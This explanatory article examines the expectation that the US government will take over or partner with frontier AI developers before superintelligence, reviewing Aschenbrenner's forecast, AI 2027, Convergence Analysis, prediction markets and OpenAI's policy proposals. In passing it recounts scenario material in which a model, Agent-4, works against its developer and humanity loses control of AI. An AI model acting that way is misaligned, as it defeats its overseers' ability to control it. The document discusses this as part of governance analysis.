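# The assumption that governments will take over or closely partner with AI developers near superintelligence

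## What it means to expect governments to step in

The step-in assumption is the expectation that a state, usually the United States, will take over the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or work closely with them, before or when one of them builds a superintelligence. Any safety plan for a superintelligence has to settle who will guard it, direct it, and answer for what it does, and the step-in assumption is one answer, often unspoken. As of December 2026, these responsibilities fall mostly on the companies themselves, known as "frontier developers", of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many people who write about the subject doubt that a government would leave these responsibilities to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in 2024 that the US government would end up running a single national effort, which he called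 The Project. Others expect a looser arrangement of contracts and security rules. A developer can also rely on the assumption without stating it, if its plan contains a step that only a government could carry out.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that people take.

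Superintelligence is a later stage, at which AI is far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. The industry still uses the word in roughly this sense, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), but the US government now uses it differently. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order meant "to replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'" in the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term is "Super Intelligence", which the order defines using the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, which would seem to include a spam filter. So a federal announcement from late 2026 about a partnership on Super Intelligence may have nothing to do with superintelligence,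 and is weak evidence that the government is preparing for it.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), a draft bill in the House of Representatives, defines an AI model as its set of weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so guarding a superintelligence would largely mean guarding the very large file that stores them.

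Nationalization is when a state takes ownership of a company or its assets. *Soft Nationalization*, a paper from the research group Convergence Analysis, calls full state ownership "total nationalization" and state control short of that "soft nationalization."

### Forms of state involvement

"The government will get involved" could mean many things. The table orders the forms of involvement from weakest to strongest. Most of its examples come from *Soft Nationalization*, which lists thirteen sets of "levers" that the US government might use.

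| Form | What passes to the state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Information, as much as the company chooses to give | White House accord, September 2026 |
| Testing and licensing | Information by right, and a veto | Federal approval of new drugs |
| Defense contracting | Use of the product, and some command over the paid work | Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works |
| Security control of staff and facilities | Command over who does the work, where, and what they may publish | Travel limits on Manhattan Project scientists |
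| Merged public-private project | Shared command over research and release | War Industries Board, First World War |
| Ownership | Profits, and command if the stake is large enough | Conrail (railroads), 1976 |

Six AI companies signed an accord with Trump in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of it as "police yourselves". An executive order in June had already set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but like the accord, it applies only to developers that agree to it (Newsday, 2026). The vetting may be less voluntary in practice. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that several AI executives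 believe the government expects early access whatever the order says, which would make the scheme close to an informal review.

Licensing makes cooperation compulsory by penalizing developers who refuse. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. Developers would have to give the energy secretary their code, training data and model weights on request, and would be fined $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Reason (2025), called it "a federally mandated veto point". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests tying similar checks to computing power, with approval required before training and again before release. However, a regulator that can block a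 release still cannot order a company to build anything, and the weights stay on the company's servers between inspections.

Under a contract, the state pays to use a company's models and to shape the work it funds. A company can normally decline, but the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts for national defense. Military dependence on the models can have a similar effect without any statute. The Cairo Review article predicts that a military that comes to need frontier models will demand assured access and the right to override the supplier.

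Under security control, the state might require clearances for researchers, restrict their foreign travel, classify their results, set the rules for physical access to data centers, or station an official on site. The company could still keep its profits and much of its research agenda. The main argument for these measures is that they would help prevent theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, a US research institute, that keeping model weights from a determined foreign state may be impossible without government assistance.

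In a merged project, the company no longer runs its own program. Belfield proposes such a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in 2024 and urged a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes much less government control. Corporations with shareholders around the world would build AGI within a framework that governments define, partly to lower the risk that a state seizes the corporations.

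A government can own part of an AI developer without having much control over it, so ownership does not always belong at the top of the scale. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*. On its own, a stake that size brings a share of the gains but very little control. A "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, can bring a lot of control but almost no money. The ranking in the table is therefore rough, and a licensing agency with real powers may control a developer more tightly than a minority shareholder does. One *Soft Nationalization* author made the same point in reply to a reader, saying that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control. The Cairo Review article mostly sets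 ownership aside and focuses on who has custody of the system, who may use it, and who decides on its release.

A plan that relies on the government to secure a data center with armed guards and security-cleared staff is not helped if the government only becomes a shareholder.

### Prediction, preference and reliance

Three sentences that a developer might put in a safety plan, all invented here, show how differently the same expectation can work.

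A company that says "We expect the federal government to take charge of the most capable systems before the end of the decade" is making a prediction that may turn out to be right or wrong, and the company may dread the prospect. *Soft Nationalization* is a prediction in this sense, since it forecasts growing state control and explicitly does not recommend any of the levers it lists.

A company that says "Decisions about superintelligence belong with an elected government, and we would welcome one as a partner" is stating a preference. The arguments for and against it concern legitimacy and the concentration of power, and the company could hold it even if it thought a government had almost no chance of stepping in.

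A company is relying on government if it says, "When a model crosses our highest risk threshold, we will move its weights to a site under federal protection." The statement contains no forecast or wish, and it reads like a promise about the company's own conduct. But the step works only if the government has by then built the site, cleared the people who work there and agreed to take the weights, and if it guards the site well.

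People easily confuse predicting that governments will step in, wanting them to, and relying on them to. A confident prediction makes reliance feel safe, and a strong preference can make people more confident in the prediction. The online essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* is more careful than most. It argues that governments will probably want control of AGI, but leaves open whether they will take control soon enough to limit its spread and whether that would be good. It also reports encounters with many alignment researchers who are certain that governments will not act in time, and others who are equally certain that they will. A plan that relies on the state depends mostly on that timing, and could fail even if a prediction that governments will eventually act proves correct.

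### A test for plans

Military planners have a method for finding beliefs of this sort. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, developed it at RAND to help the US Army plan for an uncertain world after the Cold War. They started from the premise that organizations rarely state the assumptions beneath their plans, and counted an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. In a later book with the same main title, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" and looks for those that are also "vulnerable", meaning that plausible events could overturn them. One of his examples is a corporation that has planned on a favorable ruling from a regulator. He also warns that an old assumption can become unchallengeable because everyone in the organization accepts it, which seems a real danger for a belief as widely shared as this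 one.

Applied to the step-in assumption, the method comes down to four questions about a developer.

1. Does it state the expectation? A written expectation names the agency, the form of involvement and the moment, so that outsiders can check it.
2. Has it prepared? Dewar separates "shaping" actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, from "hedging" actions, which limit the damage if it breaks. Getting staff cleared early, or agreeing on a handover procedure with an agency, would be shaping. Building strong security of its own, or committing to stop training if no help arrives, would be hedging.
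3. Which step of its plan fails without the state? If none does, the expectation is only an opinion about politics and the plan can survive its being wrong.
4. What evidence of state readiness does it offer? Readiness means that the government has the legal authority, expertise, secure facilities, plans and speed for the job. A general belief that governments care about national security doesn't establish any of these.

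Leaving the first question unanswered while giving a serious answer to the third is a bad combination, because the plan then depends on the state and its readers have no way to see that.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and estimate nothing. Suppose one step of a plan is to keep a foreign state from stealing the weights of a superintelligent model. With competent help from its own government, the developer succeeds 90% of the time. Without it, the developer succeeds 10% of the time. The government acts in time with probability 0.6, and if it acts, it is competent with probability 0.5. Help that is both timely and competent therefore arrives with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the step succeeds with probability

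0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

A developer that silently assumes state help will put this step down as 0.9.

The general formula shows where each idea from the previous pages enters. Write *p* for the chance that the state acts in time, *c* for the chance that it is competent if it acts, *h* for the success rate with competent help and *a* for the success rate when the developer is effectively alone. Then

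P(success) = *a* + *pc*(*h* − *a*).

The prediction that a government will act in time is *p*, and the gap *h* − *a*, here 0.8, measures how heavily the step relies on the state. No term represents whether anyone wants the government to step in. Even if a government were certain to act in time, the figure would rise only to 0.5 with no gain in competence. Raising the figure to 0.8 would require the product *pc* to reach 0.875.

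The example optimistically treats clumsy help as no worse than none. If a botched intervention made the step fail completely (for example, by moving the weights to a less secure building), the figure would drop from 0.34 to 0.31.

Plans usually have more than one such step, which compounds the problem. If a second step has the same numbers and depends on the same government, and the two steps succeed or fail independently given whether competent help comes, then both succeed with probability 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. The developer that takes state help for granted would report 0.81.

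The developer can hedge by raising *a*. If it spent enough on its own security to raise *a* from 0.1 to 0.4, the single step would succeed with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. That is slightly better than the 0.5 it would get from a government certain to act in time, and the developer can start without waiting for the US government.

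## Forecasts and scenarios of a government project

The best-known forecast that the US government will take over or closely partner with AI developers is "The Project", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Most later forecasters build on it or argue against it.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument runs in five steps.

1. AI improves in jumps that everyone can see. Aschenbrenner expected models to beat people with PhDs at raw problem solving by 2025 or 2026, and AI agents to start automating software engineering and other office jobs by 2027 or 2028.
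2. Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. He compares them to the physicists who dismissed Leo Szilard's early warnings about an atomic bomb and came round as the experimental results arrived.
3. Something frightens Washington. An AI might help a novice make a bioweapon, or hack a critical system on its own. He thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading developers is fairly likely to be a large part of the trigger.
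4. In 2026 or 2027, officials start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and decide that it does.
5. The developers, the big cloud companies and the government form something like a joint venture. Congress pays for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner calls the last step "The Project." He says literal nationalization is possible but expects something smoother, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The developers would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. He notes that private companies are allowed to make parts for a nuclear weapon but never to possess a finished one. By that standard, his version of the project gives private companies an unusually large role.

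His first reason for thinking a project necessary is security, which he considers sufficient by itself. He doubts that any private company could protect its weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. Securing them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside rooms built for classified material, and physical protection of the data centers.

He also thinks that superintelligence should be held only within a constitutional chain of command. Otherwise, a chief executive or an unvetted employee who went rogue might be able to use it to overthrow the government. He argues that the checks on the US military have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and had to reinstate him within five days.

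Aschenbrenner also thinks that ordinary regulation is too slow for urgent safety decisions and that competing companies would struggle to agree to delay training. For example, tests of a model's alignment may be ambiguous, and waiting three months before the next training run would give more confidence, but there may be intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Finally, he wants a government to hold an alliance of democracies together and to stop other states and terrorists from building their own superintelligence, partly by offering those states a share of the peaceful benefits.

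Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, and that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. But he gives four reasons why the United States would *need* a project, and a need produces a project only if officials recognize it and can act on it. He mostly asserts that they will, writing that once the stakes are clear, he is sure this is "how the men and women in DC will look at it". That may be right, but it is the weakest part of the argument, and a reader persuaded by the four reasons can easily overlook it.

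He is nearly certain that the government will step in eventually, but much less sure that it will do so in time. It might step in a couple of years before superintelligence or in the middle of the crisis, when the weights may already be gone. He is also openly worried about *c*, the chance in the previous section's formula that the government is competent. He raises the question of how to organize a project that works, and says that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out". A developer that cites him as grounds for relying on the government is drawing on his confidence that it will act eventually, which helps the developer's case less than confidence in its timing or competence would.

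The security reason also relies on Aschenbrenner's prediction that openly released models would fade, leaving the best algorithms and weights in a few American companies that the state could lock down. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades that prediction as wrong, since Chinese models with downloadable weights were about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones in mid-2026. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, locking down the labs does little more than delay that rival, and the case for a crash program weakens. A commenter on the scorecard disagreed, arguing that open models were still far enough behind to leave the arms race as urgent as before. A few months would matter a great deal if AI were improving very fast, which is the situation Aschenbrenner has in mind, so I would not treat this as a refutation of his forecast,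 though it does count against treating a lockdown as a lasting solution.

### The dates so far

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that as of May 2026 most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of its political forecasts had not happened or had gone into reverse. The table updates the relevant predictions to December 2026.

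| Prediction | Aschenbrenner's date | Position in December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models outdo PhDs at problem solving | 2025 or 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science | Met |
| Alarm in Washington, with officials asking about a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | Federal vetting of new models and a White House accord, both voluntary; looser controls on chip exports | Partly met |
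| A government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No merger of developers and no joint venture | Not yet due |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | They still work at their companies | Not yet due |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | None of its own; tied to the project | Nothing near that scale | Not yet due |

The second row is a judgment call. Some of the Manhattan Project language appeared early, first in the US-China commission's 2024 proposal and then, as Dubach points out, in the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 executive order that put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science. But Aschenbrenner had also expected security policy to tighten as AI improved, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China chips equivalent to its H200, an advanced AI processor, in return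 for a 25% charge. A government frightened of losing its advantage would presumably not have allowed such sales.

Government funding is far below the scale these scenarios describe. The CHIPS Act of 2022, the main federal subsidy for chipmaking, provided $39 billion plus $11 billion for research. Stargate, the biggest AI construction plan with a government launch, is a $500 billion plan by private investors. The groundwork for a secure site like the one Aschenbrenner describes is still at the recommendation stage. The think tank IFP has recommended that defense and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility.

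The verdict "not yet due" is generous in one respect, because a project running by the end of 2028 would need legislation, sites and clearances well before then. Events in 2027 will therefore be a strong indication of whether the forecast is on track. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* also treats the forecast of a government project as unresolved. Dubach judges it more harshly, partly because he reads Aschenbrenner as predicting full nationalization. Aschenbrenner actually favored a joint venture, and by that standard the growth in defense contracting is a partial success for the forecast. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its model Claude was the first to receive authorization for classified networks.

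### The Covid analogy

A lack of government action in 2026 is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he predicted that the government would seem inactive until it suddenly acted. He compares this to early 2020. In late February, hardly anyone in power took Covid seriously, and the mayor of New York was telling people to go to Broadway shows. A few weeks later, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

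The analogy does show that a government's inaction before a shock is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. It also shows that the United States can quickly spend at the scale Aschenbrenner has in mind.

It is less convincing about whether officials will see the shock coming. In March 2020, anyone could count the deaths and see the hospitals filling. In AI, the corresponding signal may be a test result on an unreleased model, seen by only a few people outside the company that developed it.

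The tasks also differ. Closing schools and mailing checks relied mostly on existing powers and agencies, while a government AGI project would need researchers with clearances, hardened data centers, and a working organization formed from companies that had been competitors. More money would speed this up, but not enough to finish it in a month. Aschenbrenner's other analogy, the atomic bomb project, is more realistic here and much less encouraging. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939 and the start of the full-scale effort in December 1941. If alarm in Washington peaked at the start of 2027 and the response took as long, the project would begin in 2029, when, by Aschenbrenner's own dates, AI systems would already be rapidly improving their successors.

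Late government help is also less useful than in a pandemic. A lockdown that starts two weeks late still slows the virus, but guards who arrive at a data center two weeks after a model is stolen can't take back the thief's copy.

He also picked cases, Covid and the Second World War, in which the US government did eventually act on an enormous scale. Estimating how often that happens would require counting the warnings that never led to anything, which the essay does not do. Even in 2020, the government paid private companies to develop vaccines but did not take over the companies, which fits the Boeing version of the forecast much better than the desert laboratory version.

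### How control grows in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over more and more of its research. As they do, the government's role grows, but more haltingly than in Aschenbrenner's scenario.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the government's involvement starts with an ordinary contract. In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly begins buying cyber and data-analysis work from OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, but its bureaucracy slows the integration. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials its model Agent-2, which is nearly as good as the best human hackers. When someone raises the option of nationalizing the company, the president's advisers, who come from the tech industry, warn against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds security requirements to the contract.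 The requirements come too late to stop China from stealing the model's weights.

The White House responds to the theft by sending military and intelligence staff to join OpenBrain's security team, not by taking over the company. By May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and some foreigners and people with AI safety sympathies lose their jobs. In August the government wiretaps employees and draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to seize the data centers of OpenBrain's competitors. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The government gets a share of management only after the public uproar that follows, through an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The government considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

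The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, and humanity eventually loses control. In the other, the company slows down to rebuild its models more safely, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The government has already joined the company's management before the split, and the committee's decision determines which ending follows. One of the writers told Lawfare, a site on national security law, that in the ending where the technical problem is solved, the committee ends up controlling the AIs, with the president as a leading member.

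Emergency powers work in this scenario largely because the other companies' leaders cooperate. They bring no lawsuits, accept token payments for their computing power, and get places in the merged organization. According to a note to the earlier contingency plan, carrying out that plan would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if they resisted.

The writers have revised their timing several times. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the Oversight Committee would come in early 2029 instead of October 2027, but the writers do not apply the figure so literally. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, three of them moved toward later dates during 2025, and two moved back toward earlier dates in early 2026. Their *Q2.5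 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. FutureSearch's forecasters, who had studied the original estimates, always expected a slower path, partly because they thought government intervention would cause delay.

These revisions are about how fast AI improves, but slower progress could also change the politics by giving officials more time to notice it. The Pentagon signed contracts with frontier developers well before late 2026, when the scenario had expected it to do so.

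The same team has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is a recommendation and "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend", so it is not an updated forecast or evidence that a government will follow the recommendation.

### One project or many levers

Convergence Analysis, whose *Soft Nationalization* lists many ways Washington could gain control, thinks forecasts of a single project are misleading. It argues that removing the AI teams of Google, Microsoft and Meta would provoke enormous legal and political resistance, because each company is worth more than a trillion dollars and its AI team is closely tied to the rest of its business. US policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead and would fear losing it. A combination of smaller measures could meet most of the government's security needs,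 so Convergence Analysis expects officials to add one measure at a time in response to events and to nationalize only as a last resort.

Three invented scenarios show how the US government might take more control of AI developers. In the first, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of leading researchers, and the US government restricts researchers' travel and stations liaison officers at the developers. In the second, set in 2029, the government responds to news of Chinese drone swarms by making security clearances mandatory and taking seats on company boards. In the third, set in 2035, a biotech startup finds that its vaccine software can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups, and the government buys the whole company. This is the only case of full ownership, and it involves a single small firm.

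A reader objected that this analysis treats AI as a normal technology. The reader argued that a government very worried about superintelligence would overcome the legal and economic obstacles, and that the result would be full nationalization or something hard to distinguish from it. One of the paper's writers replied that officials might need three to five years to become that worried, and would try smaller measures in the meantime. The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. If progress is gradual over several years, the smaller measures come first and may be enough. If AI goes from impressive to superhuman in one year, there may be no time for a sequence of measures or any other response.

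Convergence Analysis and Aschenbrenner also disagree less than either suggests. Both expect contracts, clearances and growing government influence without formal ownership. They disagree mainly about whether the leading developers will merge into one effort, and nothing up to December 2026 settles that. The vetting scheme, the accord and the Pentagon contracts are separate measures from separate parts of the government, as Convergence Analysis would expect, but they could also be the early stages of a merger.

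*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allows for both takeover and partnership. In its "US National Project" scenario, the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI and races to build systems far smarter than human experts, while trying to stop other countries from doing the same. It might centralize all the leading work or back one chosen company. Barnett and Scher expect the
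 project to begin with better security at the developers, support for computing infrastructure and export controls, some of which they saw happening already. They expect these steps to lead later to a full project or a softer version of one.

Barnett and Scher think the US government is likely to pursue a national project, though they give no probability. They also doubt that the present arrangement can last, because they have seen no credible account of how governments would stay out once AI became militarily and economically important. But they think a national project would be too dangerous to pursue and would probably fail at its own goals. China might overtake the project or threaten war, the project might lose control of its AIs, or someone inside the government might use them to seize power.

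### Probabilities

A scenario can show that a path is possible, but not that it is likely. Specifying who signs what, in which month and under which law exposes gaps that a general statement would hide. But each added detail also makes the scenario less likely, even if more vivid. If each of Aschenbrenner's five steps had an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the full sequence would have a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of *some* project would be higher, because other routes could lead to the same project. AI 2027 acknowledges that it specified the legal form of its Pentagon contract for the sake of concreteness, and expresses no confidence that this form was the most likely.

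The most careful attempt to estimate the likelihood of a government project is a 2025 workshop by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reported in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Several online markets also cover the question. On Manifold, people bet play money on *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* and *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*. Kalshi runs a real-money market, whose terms and price Octagon AI reported in spring 2026. Metaculus pools forecasts without bets, and one of its questions is whether the first AGI will come from a nationalized organization.

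| Source and date | What it asked | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, November 2024 | Whether the US government will "take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030" | 37% |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | Whether the group that develops the first AGI will "be part of a nationalized organization" | 12% |
| Manifold, January 2025 | "Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?" | 42% |
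| Manifold, January 2025 | "Will the US or UK nationalize any frontier AI labs by 2035?" | 44% |
| Manifold, January 2025 | Whether, by the middle of 2030, OpenAI will either "have the Defense Production Act applied to it" or be nationalized | 32% |
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025 | If a system that speeds up AI research tenfold first appears in the US by the end of 2035, whether it "is built and acquired via a USG-led project" | 34% |
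| Kalshi, spring 2026 | Whether Washington "takes operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030 | 40% |

The market prices deserve little weight. Most are nearly two years old. Kalshi's is newer, but only 419 contracts had changed hands, and in April 2026 the price fell nine points and recovered two days later for no known reason. The Manifold prices are barely consistent with each other: adding a second country and five more years raised the chance of nationalization only from 42% to 44%. According to Manifold's chart, the publication of *Situational Awareness* also raised the price in the OpenAI market by 15 points, so someone who cites both the essay and the price is partly counting the same opinion twice.

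How a question defines nationalization matters even more. Under the rules of one Manifold question, an arrangement that is "only similar to that between the government and military contractors" does not count, so the market would resolve against Aschenbrenner even if his Boeing model came true exactly. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* addresses this by setting separate criteria for "soft" and "hard" nationalization, with hard nationalization involving majority federal ownership.

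Anderson-Samways and Delaney were much stricter about terms. Their eleven participants, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, had to suppose that the tenfold system arrives in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development *and* acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. A president with daily reports on a training run and the power to halt it would not meet that test. The average answer was 34%, with forecasters at 28% and policy experts at 40%. The participants also divided the total by type of project:

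- a consortium of several labs under government leadership, 14%
- one private contractor working voluntarily, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- a company nationalized partway through, 4%
- a company compelled by law, 3%

About two-thirds of the 34% therefore comes from consortia and voluntary contracts, the forms closest to Aschenbrenner's joint venture. Outright nationalization, the subject of most of the markets, gets 4%. The 4% and 42% figures aren't strictly comparable, since a state could nationalize a company that never builds the decisive system, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. I suspect many bettors used "nationalized" loosely.

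The participants also saw historical data on 35 American technologies. The government led 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting every category equally gave an estimate of 59%, with a range from 21% to 88%. The participants' own forecasts were well below that estimate. *Will the US government control the first AGI*, a separate study of such base rates, warns that these rates leave out everything particular to AGI and to today's government, including how competitive China is.

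One reason participants gave for a low number directly contradicts Aschenbrenner's account, which relies on a moment when everyone can see what is coming. They doubted that the decisive threshold, a tenfold speedup in research, would attract that kind of attention, and thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to organize a project in time.

The estimate comes from eleven people in a three-hour online meeting, so it is not conclusive. Their average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, and neither the data nor the discussion changed their minds much. Still, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives the best estimate available, and it is far below the near-certainty with which people often say that governments will step in.

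However, a developer should not use 34% as *p* in its own plan. A company that needs only federal guards and a protected building needs less than a government-led project, so its chances of getting help could be higher. But it needs that help before a particular model exists, and a building that opens a year later would be useless. None of these forecasts covers whether such help would arrive in time.

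## What AI developers have said about government takeover and partnership

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published detailed proposals for what the US government should do about their most capable models. Both companies want mandatory testing and closer cooperation among democracies. Neither set of proposals calls for the government to own a developer or run a single national project.

Some statements by developers deserve more weight than others. Outsiders can hold a company to a policy paper published in its own name. A chief executive's remark in a question session shows what the executive thinks but commits the company to very little, and an employee's essay commits only the employee. The essays of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are harder to classify. He publishes them on his own website, but Anthropic released formal proposals alongside one and has changed some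 of its practices to match others.

### Altman on a government project

OpenAI's leaders raised the idea of a government project a year before Aschenbrenner did. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a blog post from May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested either a project set up by major governments, which many existing AI efforts would join, or an agreement to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. They also thought that superintelligence projects would eventually need an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

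Altman discussed the subject again around March 1, 2026, while taking questions on X about OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. He wrote that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He added that this did not "seem super likely on the current trajectory", but called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important".

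Altman tentatively favors a government project but doesn't expect one, and he firmly wants the government to partner with AI developers. These preferences and this prediction don't show whether OpenAI's safety plan needs the government.

Altman also wrote that he was "terrified" of a world in which AI companies "act like they have more power than the government" (quoted in Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift*, 2026). But in the same session he pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thinks it violates the Constitution.

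During the session, a developer in Missouri asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's government contracts would compel it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. "No," she replied, and added, "We control which models we deploy". If she is right, a Pentagon contract with OpenAI is weak evidence that the government is about to take charge of an AGI, because OpenAI would decide whether the Pentagon could use it. But she was describing the contracts as they stood, and the president might be able to demand more under the Defense Production Act.

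### OpenAI's policy papers

In May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework, under which it manages severe risks from its own models, was still the foundation of its approach. A few days later, it wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape the future of AI, "not any one company or organization". The next day, it published a much more specific document, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which is a blueprint for a federal law.

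The blueprint gives the main role to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computing. Once CAISI has enough skilled staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, which would be the developer's decision. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

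OpenAI argues for keeping CAISI's powers modest. It says that new agencies take time to become competent, that a slow evaluator could discourage the small, frequent updates OpenAI considers beneficial, and that several sources of expertise are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper".

Under this scheme a slow government can't hold up a release, so OpenAI doesn't rely on the state to keep its schedule, but the public's protection still depends on CAISI. An evaluation prevents harm only if CAISI finishes in time, finds the danger, and persuades the developer to act. Suppose the chances of these are 80%, 50% and 75% (the numbers are invented). The evaluation would stop or fix a dangerous model 30% of the time, and the rest of the time the model would be released on schedule. Giving CAISI a veto that it always used would raise the figure only to 40%. Doubling its skill at finding dangers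 would raise it to 60%, so OpenAI has some reason to put competence before new powers.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, objected that OpenAI had presented "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" as a list of obligations. This is a little harsh about CAISI, since OpenAI spells out the money, staff and authority that CAISI would need. But OpenAI's blueprint sets no date for CAISI to be ready, so it is of limited use to a developer that expects AI to start improving itself soon.

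OpenAI also lists advantages of the federal government "that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. It does not argue for moving the most dangerous models into government facilities, though these advantages could support that argument. It would have companies secure their own unreleased weights, and it wants classified computers mainly for testing. It comes closest to proposing a stronger government role when it recommends "strategic compute capacity" so that the United States could "evaluate, govern, and deploy" frontier systems when national security demands it.

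A passage in OpenAI's *Our principles* comes closer to relying on governments than anything in the blueprint. The company expects periods in which it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". If OpenAI means this literally, its progress in those periods depends on governments being ready to help. If a government weren't ready, the company would have to choose between waiting and going ahead without it.

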